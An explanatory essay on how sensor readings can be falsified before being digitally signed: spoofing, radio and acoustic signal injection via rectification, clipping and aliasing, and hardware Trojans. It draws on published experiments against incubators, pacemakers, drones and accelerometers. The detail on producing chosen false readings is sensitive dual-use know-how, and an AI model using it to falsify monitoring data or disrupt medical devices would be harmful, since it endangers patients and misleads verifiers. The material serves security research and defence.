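# Sensor spoofing and signal injection before data is signed

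## What a signature on a sensor reading proves

Sensor spoofing and signal injection make a sensor report something false by acting on the sensor itself instead of on the software that reads it. In spoofing, an attacker feeds the sensor a fake version of the kind of signal it is designed to measure, such as a radio transmission that imitates a navigation satellite. In signal injection, the attacker changes the sensor's output with a stimulus it is not meant to respond to, such as sound aimed at a motion sensor or radio waves that its wiring picks up. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) listed medical devices, drones, hard drives and cameras among the systems that researchers had attacked by injection, though all the openly reported attacks had taken place in laboratories.

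These attacks matter most when someone relies on readings from a distant device that someone else controls. For example, a ship broadcasts its position, a truck records its driver's hours, and a company reports how much power its AI data center draws. The usual protection for such data is a digital signature, which the device computes from the data with a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows which key produced it and that the data hasn't changed since it was signed. But the device signs the data near the end of a series of physical and electrical steps, and it will sign a number that began as a false signal just as it would a true one.

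### The path of one reading

Suppose a warehouse stores vaccines at 4 °C. To check that they stay cold, their owner in another city relies on a thermometer that signs its readings. The owner is the verifier, the party that uses signed readings to check a claim. The company running the warehouse is the operator, the party that controls the equipment and its surroundings and may have a reason to mislead the verifier.

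The reading starts as an air temperature. A transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into a voltage or current, might produce 500 millivolts at 0 °C and 10 more for each degree, so 4 °C produces 540 millivolts. An amplifier strengthens the voltage and a filter smooths out rapid flicker (the arithmetic here ignores both). The analog-to-digital converter then samples the voltage at intervals and turns each sample into a number, here 540. A processor converts that number back to 4.0 °C, adds the time and the thermometer's serial number, and signs the result. The signed message goes to the owner's computer, which checks the signature.

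After the converter, the system handles only numbers. Fu and Xu (2018) give the example of a drone whose flight software reads the gyroscope's output as an integer and never deals with the physical motion itself. Putting the transducer, converter and processor on a single chip does not help much, even if cryptography protects everything that leaves the chip. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that sound can still disturb the moving parts inside.

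### Signatures, attestation and isolated code

The device holds a secret key *sk*, and its maker publishes the matching public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the device computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The verifier then runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which accepts or rejects the signature. In a sound scheme, nobody without *sk* can find an acceptable σ for a new message in any practical amount of time, and changing a single byte of *m* makes the check fail. A passing check therefore proves only that something that held *sk* signed exactly these bytes. It does not prove when they were signed. A message signed on Monday still passes on Thursday, so designers usually have the verifier send a fresh random number that the device must include in *m*.

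Attestation gives a verifier some evidence of what signed a reading. It is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. Many designs use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and cryptographic fingerprints of the software the device has loaded. The TPM signs these fingerprints, and the verifier compares them with those of software it has approved. The TPM's maker vouches for the chip by signing a certificate for a key it installs at the factory, so the verifier has to trust the maker as well. Attested telemetry is a stream of measurements signed by a device that can attest in this way.

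Malicious software on the device could still swap one number for another between the converter and the signature. A trusted execution environment closes most of this gap. The hardware walls off part of the processor's working space from the ordinary operating system, so that code inside can run and hold keys even when the rest of the machine is compromised. In *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), Liu, Saroiu and colleagues built one around a GPS receiver. On phone-type processors they used ARM's TrustZone, which provides the separation in hardware. On a PC they altered the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs several operating systems side by side, so that only an isolated virtual machine could reach the receiver. When the main operating system queried the receiver's port, the response indicated that nothing was plugged in.

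If all of this works, the vaccine owner can conclude that a genuine thermometer of known make, running approved code, took the number 540 from its converter and reported 4.0 °C. To infer the temperature of the vaccines, the owner must also assume that the air at the transducer was like the air in the rest of the room and that only temperature affected the voltage. Cryptographic keys can't establish either assumption, since one is about the building and the other about the wiring.

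### Four ways a signed reading can be false

Suppose the cooling fails and the warehouse warms to 12 °C. The thermometer should now produce 620 millivolts, but the owner could still receive a reading of 4.0 °C in four different ways.

One threat is tampering after digitization, where someone changes 12.0 to 4.0 in the device's memory, on the network or in a database. Signing addresses this, since a change made after the signature makes the check fail, and isolated code with attestation covers most changes made before it. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *French Supermarket Hack* (2026) reported that attackers had altered refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets, stretching some defrost cycles to eight hours. This reportedly delayed the alarms, and hundreds of shops threw food away. The attackers did not need to deceive a sensor. A separate thermometer with its own key, reporting to someone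 outside the shop, would probably have exposed the warming early.

Signal injection acts earlier in the chain, on the voltage that reaches the converter. If interference on the thermometer's wiring lowers the voltage by 80 millivolts, the converter receives 540 millivolts instead of 620. That voltage is real, and nothing distinguishes it from the 540 millivolts that cold air produces. The device is genuine and its code is unmodified, so the signature and the attestation both pass. The next section explains how interference can produce a steady, believable offset.

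An attacker can make a sensor produce a false reading without exploiting any flaw in its electronics, by feeding it a counterfeit of the signal it measures. The clearest case is a satellite navigation receiver, which computes its position from radio signals and will compute a wrong one from well-made imitations. In the warehouse, the nearest equivalent would be holding a cold plate in front of an infrared thermometer pointed at a pallet. In both cases the sensor works as designed, but the signal comes from the wrong source.

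The last and simplest way is for the operator to put the thermometer in a small chilled box or a domestic refrigerator and let the room warm. Every part of the chain still works correctly, but the owner wrongly believes the measured air is the room's air. The air at the transducer is at 4 °C, the voltage is 540 millivolts, and a technician recalibrating the instrument would find nothing wrong with it.

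Technical papers often mention attacks that change the physical property a sensor measures, but then set them aside. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen study only manipulations that cause a mismatch between the physical property at the sensor and its digitized version. This excludes heating a temperature sensor with an open flame, because the reading still matches the temperature at the sensor. Liu and colleagues list a lighter held next to a temperature sensor among the attacks their system does not cover. Both exclusions are reasonable for papers about circuits and software, but as a result, the attack that requires the least skill gets the least study.

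Dua, Bulusu and colleagues (2014), in *Combating Software and Sybil Attacks to Data Integrity in Crowd-Sourced Embedded Systems*, called this attack "physical data poisoning" and argued that it should be rare. They had built a small device whose TPM signs its temperature samples, but their wider concern was data collected from the public, such as traffic reports from phones. Without signing, one person can fake a traffic jam by running many simulated phones, whereas with signing they must recruit drivers to go slowly on a real street. That is much more effort for a prank, so the argument seems right for crowds of phone users. It applies poorly to the warehouse, where there is one sensor, one company with a lot of spoiled stock to hide, and a chilled box that costs very little. An operator with a chilled box has no reason to extract the TPM's secret key, which took specialized skills, about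 six months and some $200,000 of equipment in an attack on an obsolete TPM that the same paper cites.

### Outsiders and operators

Much therefore depends on who is trying to falsify the reading. It could be an outsider attacking someone else's sensor, or an operator using a sensor on its own premises to deceive a verifier.

An outsider is suspected of tampering with the weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris in April 2026. The betting site Polymarket was then using the station's readings to settle wagers on the city's daily high temperature. According to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (2026), the reading jumped to 22 °C on the evening of April 6, after averaging 18 °C that afternoon, and reached 22 °C again on April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After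 Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) put the two spikes at 4 °C and 5 °C, each enough to set the day's high, and noted that the airport needs these readings to operate safely. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one trader made a profit of $21,398 from a $119 bet on the second date. Weather enthusiasts guessed that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The national forecasting service, Météo-France, complained to the police, who had not confirmed a cause by late April.

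If somebody did heat that thermometer, a signature would not have exposed it, because the station would have signed the 22 °C reading and the check would have passed. The readings looked suspicious because they rose suddenly in the evening and, according to an analysis cited by NPR, no other weather station in the area recorded the jump. Polymarket responded by settling its bets on a thermometer at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, where largely the same problem remains.

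An outsider of this kind has to reach the sensor, act quickly, and leave before anyone comes. Operators, such as truck drivers who tamper with the tachographs that record their own hours, face none of these pressures. They can experiment on the actual sensor in private for weeks, watching its output as they go, and a failed attempt does them no harm if nobody else sees it. They often decide where the sensor sits, what powers it and which other instruments are nearby, so they can make the neighboring readings agree. They can also introduce a change over days, which leaves no spike for an enthusiast to notice. If an inspector finds the thermometer inside a box, the operator may be able to blame a delivery.

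The operator also has some disadvantages, because verifiers know who the operator is and can write inspections and penalties into a contract before the first reading arrives. Nobody can do that with an anonymous gambler. Still, most published experiments study outside attackers. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen assume an attacker who has no direct physical access to the system and cannot alter the quantity being measured. Neither limit applies to an operator, so the success rates in such experiments are better treated as a minimum for what an operator could achieve than as an estimate.

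### Treaty monitors and trusted phones

People who verify arms control treaties worked on the operator's version of the problem decades before anyone built a phone that signs its data. To verify a nuclear test ban, one country places seismometers in another's ground, and each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptography at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, described the laboratory's solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). The scheme links two or more authentication channels, each controlled by a different party, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. All the parties would have to collude to forge data undetectably, and none of the data has to be secret from anyone. Simmons concluded that nearly two decades of development had produced a complete technical solution.

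The conclusion depends on an assumption, stated at the start of the paper, that the data acquisition system works and that deception is possible only by forging, modifying or retransmitting the data. In the terms used above, Simmons solved the problem of tampering after digitization but did not address the other three.

In practice, that assurance came from physical protection. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) describes seismometers in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole, which was backfilled with concrete and inspected at random. The keys were generated inside the package only after both sides had sealed it, because otherwise a government could disown an awkward message by claiming that the official with the key had defected. Seismometers also happen to suit this arrangement, since they measure ground movement and will register anyone digging towards them. The assembly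 is solid enough that the instruments can be relied on to detect most tampering themselves. A thermometer can't be relied on in the same way, because someone could enclose it in a cold box without causing a sudden change in temperature.

The international network that monitors nuclear tests combines signatures with physical security and checks on the measurements themselves. Slides from Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describe stations that sign their data and analysts who exclude data that fails the signature check from event detection. The equipment sits in a locked vault or building with an intrusion switch, and seismic and other waveform stations send the switch's state in the same stream as the measurements. Analysts also watch the background for sudden changes and compare each station's signal with the rest of the network. That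 comparison can catch a false signal that entered before the data was signed, and it is essentially what the weather enthusiasts did in Paris.

Computer scientists returned to the question around 2009, after smartphone applications had begun to collect locations, photographs and air-quality readings from the public, which users could easily fake. In *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing* (2009), Dua, Bulusu and colleagues proposed attaching a TPM to the sensing hardware. In *Toward trustworthy mobile sensing* (2010), Gilbert, Cox and colleagues observed that a signing service outside the phone cannot verify values from the phone's own sensors, and that if a sensor signs everything it measures, the owner has no secure way to blur a reading for privacy. They proposed a phone platform built on a TPM to solve both problems. At the same workshop, Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman presented two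 designs in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010). One relied on a TPM and isolated software. The other, which was more secure but more demanding, put the signing into the sensor itself, an idea they also patented in *Trusted sensors* (2014).

Saroiu and Wolman also co-wrote the 2012 GPS paper with Liu and colleagues, which warned more pointedly that simply signing a reading is insufficient and can even be insecure. Their example was a GPS receiver with a simulated mode, in which it outputs positions where it has never been. A signature over the coordinates alone would still be valid. They proposed that one signature cover both the reading and the settings that affect it, so that a simulated position would be labeled as simulated. This works because the mode is a setting inside the receiver, which trusted code can read. If someone outside the building transmits imitation satellite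 signals instead, the receiver stays in its ordinary mode, and the signed record will show the false position as an ordinary reading.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen stated the limit in its most general form: the conversion from a physical quantity to an analog one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". To authenticate a message, the sender must do something with a key that an impostor could not do, and neither warm air nor a voltage has a key. This strong claim looks correct for quantities like temperature, sound or current. Some signals, such as those used in satellite navigation, do come from a sender who could sign them. That sender can authenticate its message before it reaches the sensor, although a genuine message can still arrive late or in the wrong place.

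The claim also leaves room for weaker evidence. A verifier can disturb the sensor in a way the operator could not predict and check whether the output responds as it should. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of this type for future nuclear treaties, which will need a way to authenticate the hardware and software of measuring systems. The test issues physical challenges and uses the responses as an indicator of tampering across the whole system at once, including the analog parts that a signature does not cover.

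## How interference enters a sensor's electronics

In the warehouse example, interference that lowers the thermometer's voltage by 80 millivolts makes a 12 °C room read as 4 °C. A steady shift like this is hard to produce because temperature changes over minutes, and the thermometer's filter removes anything much faster. The radio waves that its wires pick up reverse direction millions of times a second, so they average to zero over any longer period. Signal injection works because real circuits are imperfect, and a component somewhere between the wire and the converter turns the fast oscillation into a slow voltage.

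*SoK* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes this by adding one term to the usual engineering model of a sensor. In that model, each component takes an input *x* and some unavoidable noise *n* and produces an output *f*(*x*, *n*), which becomes the next component's input. An attacker transmits a physical signal *a*, and an unintended path *h* converts it into a voltage inside the circuit, so the component's noise becomes *n* + *h*(*a*). In the thermometer, *h* could be a wire acting as an antenna and *f* the amplifier after it. The amplifier receives the true and false signals as a single voltage and processes them together.

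Yan and colleagues divided attacks into injection steps, which get a disturbance into the circuit, and shaping steps, which turn it into a believable reading. They could describe most published attacks as chains of fewer than five steps.

### Wires that act as antennas

A changing electromagnetic field produces a small voltage in any conductor. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK* that the effect is strongest when the conductor is about a quarter of a wavelength long. A wave that oscillates a billion times a second (1 gigahertz) is 30 centimeters long, so a 7.5-centimeter wire picks it up well. A wave at 1 hertz is 300,000 kilometers long and barely affects a hand-sized circuit. An attacker therefore usually has to send a slow signal on a carrier, a fast wave whose strength rises and falls with the slow signal, as in AM radio.

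It is difficult to predict how well a particular product will pick up a particular wave. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that waves leaking through gaps in a metal shield form a complicated pattern inside it, and that engineers have to test each design in detail. Outsiders usually test an identical device they have bought, while an operator can test the sensor itself.

Small circuits are harder to reach with radio signals, and interference with the wiring inside a chip is negligible up to several gigahertz. In 2020, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen still listed radio attacks on sensors with a built-in converter and processor as an open question. Sound can disturb such chips by making their moving parts resonate, as the next section explains.

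Interference can also arrive through a cable. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen compare two experiments in which Chaouki Kasmi and José Lopes Esteves injected voice commands into smartphones. Injection through the air needed 40 watts at 2 meters and 200 watts at 4 meters, while half a watt was enough at up to 10 meters through the power line of a charging phone. This matters for monitoring because the operator normally supplies the electricity. A second thermometer may not help, because interference on a shared supply can reach all the redundant sensors at once, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

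### Recovering a slow signal from a fast one

An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant. A real amplifier deviates slightly from this, and a common approximation adds a squared term:

*y* = *c*₁*x* + *c*₂*x*²

Suppose the input is the true temperature voltage *s* plus interference of amplitude *a* and frequency *f*, so that *x* = *s* + *a* cos(2π*ft*). Because cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, the square is

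*x*² = *s*² + 2*sa* cos(2π*ft*) + *a*²/2 + (*a*²/2) cos(4π*ft*)

The filter after the amplifier removes every term that still oscillates at *f* or 2*f*, which leaves

*y* = *c*₁*s* + *c*₂*s*² + *c*₂*a*²/2

The first two terms are present without any interference, and calibration allows for them. The last is a new constant voltage that depends only on the amplifier and the strength of the interference. If *c*₁ is 1, *c*₂ is −0.04 per volt and *a* is 2 volts, this voltage is −0.08 volts, the 80 millivolts that hide the warm room. Two volts would be a lot for a wire to pick up, but many transducers produce only a few millivolts, so an attacker needs a much smaller offset to fool them.

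Engineers call this effect rectification. Because the offset follows *a*², an attacker who slowly varies the strength of the carrier can make the output trace a chosen curve, or even speech, with some distortion from the squaring. An attacker can also make the output vary by sending two steady waves of different frequencies. Their squared sum contains a component at the difference between the frequencies, so waves at 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 hertz produce a ripple at 1 hertz.

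A filter after the amplifier can't remove the offset, because the offset changes as slowly as the temperature itself. The filter can also make the attack harder to notice, because it removes the leftover carrier, the best evidence that something was wrong. Yan and colleagues similarly warn that steep filters, which help against aliasing (described below), can hide traces of anything that happened earlier in the circuit.

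### Saturation

An amplifier can't produce a voltage outside the range of its power supply. When the input would push the output past that range, the amplifier saturates and the output stays flat at its limit. This clipping can also shift the output's average voltage.

Suppose the thermometer's amplifier can output anything from 0 to 1,000 millivolts. The room is at 12 °C, so the output should be 620 millivolts. Interference rapidly flips the signal between 540 millivolts too high and 540 too low. The low swings bring the output down to 80 millivolts, but the high swings, which would reach 1,160, stop at the amplifier's limit of 1,000. The filter averages 80 and 1,000 to get 540 millivolts, and the thermometer signs a reading of 4.0 °C.

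The average shifts because the true output was closer to one of the amplifier's limits than the other. If the true output had been 500 millivolts, the amplifier would have clipped both swings equally and the average would have stayed at 500. A much stronger interfering signal can hold the output at its limit, which stops the sensor from measuring at all instead of producing a believable false reading.

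The diodes that protect chips from static electricity clip voltages in a similar way. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Selvaraj and colleagues, who aimed a transmitter of less than 2 watts at a microcontroller's input pins from up to a meter away. The transmitter produced a steady offset over a wide range of frequencies, which suggests that an attacker doesn't always need to find the frequency a wire picks up best.

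### Aliasing

Interference that reaches the converter as a fast oscillation can still become a slow signal there, because the converter records the voltage only at separate instants. Take a converter that samples 1,000 times a second. A tone at 2,000 hertz completes exactly two cycles between one sample and the next, so every sample catches the same point on the wave. If the tone has amplitude *A* and phase φ at the start, sample number *n* is

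*A* sin(2π × 2000 × *n*/1000 + φ) = *A* sin(4π*n* + φ) = *A* sin φ

This does not depend on *n*. The data show a constant offset, anywhere between −*A* and +*A* depending on the phase.

If a sensor takes 1,000 samples per second, a 2,001-hertz tone completes 2.001 cycles between samples, so each sample falls a thousandth of a cycle later in the wave. After 1,000 samples, or one second, the recorded values have traced one complete cycle, so the data contain a 1-hertz wave that never existed in the circuit. In general, a tone at frequency *f* appears at |*f* − *k* × *f*ₛ|, where *f*ₛ is the sampling rate and *k* is the whole number nearest to *f*/*f*ₛ.

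The standard precaution is a filter in front of the converter that weakens, but does not completely remove, signals above half the sampling rate, which here is 500 hertz. The simplest kind, made of one resistor and one capacitor, passes a fraction 1/√(1 + (*f*/500)²) of a tone at *f* hertz if its cutoff is 500 hertz. At 2,000 hertz that fraction is 24%, so a 330-millivolt tone could produce an 80-millivolt offset.

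An attacker has less dependable control with aliasing than with rectification. If the converter's clock ran fast by 0.05%, it would take 1,000.5 samples a second, and the constant offset from the 2,000-hertz tone would become a 1-hertz wave. A rectified offset does not depend on the clock. Converters also contain amplifiers, so both effects can occur in one component. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report tests on six converters from four manufacturers. All six converters recovered slow signals from fast carriers, some of them over a broad range of frequencies. For others, a 100-hertz change in the carrier could determine whether the signal came through fully.

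### Experiments on heart implants, microphones and thermometers

Most later work on radio injection builds on the experiments in *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013). The team first targeted pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which sense the heartbeat through wires called leads. A pacemaker holds back its pulses when it detects a natural beat, so a false heartbeat can stop it, and a false abnormal rhythm can make a defibrillator deliver a shock. The team produced both effects with transmitters of 10 watts or less. The leads are long enough to pick up fairly low-frequency waves, so the team could transmit in the frequency range that the implants measure and did not need a nonlinear component.

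In open air, this worked at up to 1.67 meters. With the leads and devices submerged in salt water, which conducts somewhat like the human body, the range fell to about 5 centimeters, according to USSLab's *Ghost Talk* web page. The danger to patients is therefore much smaller than the open-air result suggests. An ordinary industrial sensor lacks this protection because it isn't surrounded by salt water.

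The team used the second set of targets, webcams and Bluetooth headsets, to test the route through a nonlinear amplifier. They put sound on a high-frequency carrier, which the wiring between the microphone and its amplifier picked up. An 80-milliwatt source was enough at distances of up to a meter. The injected sound drowned out real conversation and was clear enough for a music-recognition service to identify. Interference Technology's *New security risk affects sensors in cardiac devices consumer electronics* describes a demonstration in which the researchers used injected key tones to get through an automated banking line to credit card information. They also replaced the audio of a Skype call with James Earl Jones reading "The Raven".

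In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues studied temperature sensors, where a small constant offset is enough to do harm. They first fed interference directly into individual amplifiers and measured the resulting offset. Over small ranges, the offset was proportional to the power of the interference, as the formula above predicts, since power is proportional to *a*². At higher power, it grew more slowly. At some frequencies the offset was negative, so an attacker could push the reading up or down by choosing the frequency.

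The team then aimed transmissions at complete products, including newborn incubators, soldering irons and 3D printers. These contained the main types of electrical thermometer: thermistors, thermocouples and resistance sensors. With a source of about 3 watts, the team changed the reported temperatures by at least 0.5 °C at distances of up to 6 meters. Through a thick wall, they raised an incubator's reading of skin temperature by 3.4 °C or lowered it by 4.5 °C. An incubator that relies on a reading 4.5 °C too low will keep heating an infant who is already warm enough. The attack did not trigger the temperature alarms, which depend on the same sensor. By varying the strength of the transmission, the team also made the temperature curve spell "HI".

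The warehouse operator needs a shift of −8 °C, nearly twice what Tu and colleagues achieved through the wall. A transmitter right beside the thermometer might produce that shift, but the chilled box would still be cheaper. Interference becomes more attractive where a box would be obvious or impossible, as with the energy meters in a later section.

### How surveys organize the field

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen grouped attacks by how the disturbance arrives (radio waves, cables, sound, or light and heat) and then by which of five weaknesses they exploit: resonance, nonlinearity, poor filtering, poor shielding and processing algorithms that are easy to fool. Of the 29 attacks in their summary, 22 depend on resonance, which includes wires that resonate as antennas, and 12 on nonlinearity. Comparisons of range and power across these studies are rough because the original papers often left out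 the equipment's power, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen had to look it up in data sheets.

Yan, Kevin Fu, Wenyuan Xu and colleagues focused more on what each component does to a signal than on how the signal arrives. They described attacks as chains of steps, which lets a designer apply lessons from one sensor to another. For example, researchers had attacked microphones with radio waves followed by aliasing, and had disturbed gyroscopes with sound. Combining the sound from the second attack with the aliasing from the first gives an attack that others had already used on accelerometers. Because that attack was already known, deriving it is weak evidence that the method can predict new ones. The paper also predicted that the same combination would work on magnetometers, but five years later Xiao and colleagues still listed sound attacks on magnetometers as unexplored.

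Xiao and colleagues defined an out-of-band vulnerability as a security risk that arises when a sensor responds to something outside its intended function. They divided these vulnerabilities into two types. In an *out-of-range* vulnerability, the signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound at a microphone. In a *cross-field* vulnerability, the signal is of the wrong kind, such as radio waves at a thermometer. They also sorted signals into seven kinds (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) and arranged the possible conversions between them in a grid. An injection attack is possible if some path through the grid leads from the attacker's signal to a voltage.

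Their review of attacks covers 62 papers in 23 groups. The sensors include microphones, motion sensors, cameras, touchscreens, pressure sensors and thermometers. Five of the groups concern only eavesdropping on a sensor, which the other two surveys leave out, so the total can't be compared directly with Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's 29.

The three surveys disagree on what "out-of-band" means. The *Ghost Talk* attack on heart implants used waves at the frequencies the implants measure. Yan and colleagues classify attacks by frequency, so they called it in-band. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen called it out-of-band because an implant's lead should respond only to the tissue it touches. Xiao and colleagues' definitions would make it a cross-field attack.

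Xiao and colleagues also rated how practical each attack is, based on the knowledge it requires, its range, and the cost and size of the equipment. Ultrasonic attacks on microphones rated high because they need no detailed knowledge of the model and have worked at about 20 meters. Radio attacks rated low because they usually require advance testing, have a short range and often use laboratory equipment that costs more than $10,000. These ratings help in judging the risk from outsiders, but most of the obstacles hardly matter to an operator.

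### Weaknesses that a supplier builds in

The weaknesses described so far are accidental, and their strength varies from one sensor model to the next. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines weaknesses that someone adds on purpose before the sensor reaches its user. A hidden malicious change to a circuit is called a hardware Trojan. Most earlier research was on Trojans that sit in digital chips and respond to particular data or instructions. The one in *SenTrojan* sits in the analog part of the sensor, before the converter, and responds to a physical signal such as light, sound or radio waves.

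The team built two versions. One adds a small circuit that watches for a trigger signal and then switches the sensor's output to a false value. The other, which has no separate trigger circuit, exaggerates an existing imperfection in the sensor, such as an amplifier's nonlinearity, to make ordinary signal injection far more effective.

The tests covered 14 modified sensors of six types: light, temperature, sound, infrared, pressure and inclination. In 50 attempts on each sensor, the trigger worked 82% to 100% of the time, and more than 95% on average. No modified sensor was triggered by accident, but the tests lasted from several minutes to three days, much less than years of service. Without the trigger, the readings were more than 97% similar to those of unmodified sensors.

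Interference could lower one unmodified temperature sensor's reading by 2.2 °C or raise it by 5.6 °C. After a change to the sensor's wiring that added no components, the same method lowered the reading by up to 11.6 °C or raised it by up to 27.1 °C, more than enough to hide that a warehouse was warm. The trigger signal had no effect on one inclination sensor before modification, but afterwards it made the sensor misreport its angle by up to 159°.

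Some of the modified sensors also kept giving false readings after the trigger stopped, until someone reset them. Signal injection otherwise works only while the attacker keeps transmitting, which is one of its main limits. With these sensors, an attacker could send the trigger once, and a radio monitor installed the next day would detect nothing unusual.

A Trojan of this kind undermines trust in attested telemetry. The maker's certificate does not cover the amplifier, the wiring or the board assembler's work, so the attestation would still pass. Wang and colleagues argue that a Trojan could enter during design, chip production, assembly or repair, which different companies often handle. If the operator chooses the supplier or sends the sensor out for maintenance, the verifier has to consider that the operator and that company may be cooperating.

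Routine testing is unlikely to find a sensor Trojan. Xiao and colleagues observe that manufacturers mostly test accuracy with the signals a sensor normally measures, and that standard interference tests cover only certain frequencies. A Trojan that responds only to an unusual signal lasting several seconds would pass both. Still, the Trojans may be easier to detect than the figures imply. One modified temperature sensor differed from its unmodified counterpart by an average of 2.2% in tests from 20 °C to 80 °C. If that percentage applies to the reading in degrees, the error is around 1 °C at 50 °C. A calibration laboratory would notice this, but might simply correct it. The power use of several modified sensors also changed by more than 10%. Most of the Trojans were prototypes on circuit boards that anyone opening the case would see, although the team shrank one, for a microphone, to about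 6 by 2 millimeters.

Wang and colleagues expect that an inspector with a trustworthy sensor for comparison could detect the version with added components by measuring the circuit's electrical impedance. The version that only adjusts existing parts is harder to detect, because its changes can fall within normal manufacturing variation. Even an inspector who found such a sensor might have trouble proving that it was not just cheap or badly made. The comparison also fails if the reference sensor comes from the same supplier.

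## Sound and laser attacks on motion sensors and microphones

Radio interference enters a sensor mostly through its wiring, so it does not easily reach a sensor whose transducer and converter share one small chip. Many motion sensors in phones, cars and drones are built this way. They are MEMS sensors, which have microscopic moving parts etched in silicon, and sound can push those parts directly.

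### How sound imitates acceleration

An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the chip speeds up, the mass lags behind. The mass and a fixed plate beside it form a capacitor whose capacitance changes as the mass moves, and a circuit converts that change into a voltage. The sensor therefore infers acceleration from how far the mass has moved.

Let *x* be the distance by which the mass lags, *m* its mass, *k* the stiffness of the springs and *c* the damping. If the chip accelerates at *a* while a sound wave pushes on the mass with a force *F*, then

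*m* *x*″ + *c* *x*′ + *k* *x* = *m* *a* + *F*

where *x*′ and *x*″ are the velocity and acceleration of the mass relative to the chip. For slow movements the first two terms are negligible. Without sound, that leaves *x* = *ma*/*k*, and the circuit only has to multiply *x* by *k*/*m* to get the acceleration. But *F* appears in the equation next to *ma*, so a push from a sound wave moves the mass exactly as an acceleration of *F*/*m* would.

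Most sounds push a motion sensor's mass too weakly to matter, unless they make it resonate. A mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* has a natural frequency, *f*₀ = (1/2π)√(*k*/*m*), and pushes in time with it build up, as they do on a swing. A steady force *F* moves the mass by *F*/*k*, while an alternating force of the same strength at *f*₀ moves it *Q* times as far, where *Q* = √(*km*)/*c* is large when the damping *c* is weak.

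Suppose the resonant frequency *f*₀ is 3,000 hertz and the quality factor *Q* is 10. An acceleration *a* of 1 g, that of a falling object, moves the mass by *a*/(2π*f*₀)², or about 28 nanometers. A 3,000-hertz tone can swing the mass just as far with a force of a tenth of its weight.

In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested this model by putting an accelerometer on a platform that vibrated 70 times a second and playing a tone at the sensor's resonant frequency from a speaker above it. The output was the sum of the platform's motion and the motion caused by the tone, as the model predicts.

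A resonating mass swings back and forth thousands of times a second, far more often than a car or wrist does. This produces a believable reading only because of the circuit weaknesses described in the previous section, mainly aliasing in the converter and clipping in the amplifier.

A gyroscope measures rotation with a similar mass that vibrates constantly along one line. When the chip turns, the moving mass drifts sideways relative to it, just as a ball rolled across a merry-go-round seems to curve. This is the Coriolis effect, and the sideways acceleration is 2Ω*v*, where Ω is the rate of rotation and *v* is the speed of the mass. The sensor measures this sideways movement, which sound at the right frequency can also cause. Manufacturers usually place gyroscope resonances above 20,000 hertz, the upper limit of human hearing, so that everyday noise does not disturb them. As a result, a deliberate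 attack can be inaudible.

### Crashing a drone

Engineers already knew that loud noise makes MEMS gyroscopes less accurate. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use this to bring down a drone. They played pure tones at 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers, and seven resonated, some at audible frequencies. Although these seven were not moving, their readings fluctuated up to dozens of times more than usual.

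The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker 10 centimeters above each one. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software used the gyroscope readings without checking them, so its motor commands swung between their minimum and maximum values. The other drone was unaffected because the sound disturbed only the gyroscope's readings of left and right turns, which the drone's magnetometer also measured.

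The test was unrealistic because the drone carried the attacker's speaker. The team calculated that the same speaker would work from at most 17 centimeters away, and that a source producing 140 decibels at 1 meter could work from about 37 meters, but they did not test the longer range. However, the count of seven vulnerable models may be too low. For five of the eight models that showed no effect, the manufacturers' data sheets listed resonant frequencies that the team had failed to find.

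They also tried shielding one gyroscope with paper, acrylic, aluminum and foam. The materials performed about equally well and reduced the disturbance to between 16% and 60% of its original size, depending on the axis. A later experiment disproved Son and colleagues' expectation that the compact case of an iPhone 5S would protect its gyroscope completely.

### Choosing what an accelerometer reports

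A crash is easy to notice. Someone who wants to falsify a record needs the sensor to produce a particular wrong value, and this was the aim of *WALNUT*. Trippel and colleagues tested two copies each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, with a speaker 10 centimeters above the bare chips. They distinguished two levels of attack:

- *Output biasing* relies on a filter that lets some of the resonant vibration through to the converter, where aliasing turns it into a slow signal. It lasts only while the sound stays in step with the converter's clock. It worked on 15 models (75%).
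- *Output control* relies on an amplifier that clips the vibration unevenly, which leaves a constant offset for as long as the sound plays. It worked on 13 models (65%).

Eleven models had both weaknesses and only three had neither. All three were automotive sensors made by Murata, and the team noted that most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the others. Two copies of the same model always behaved alike, so an outsider can learn a lot about a model from a chip bought in a shop.

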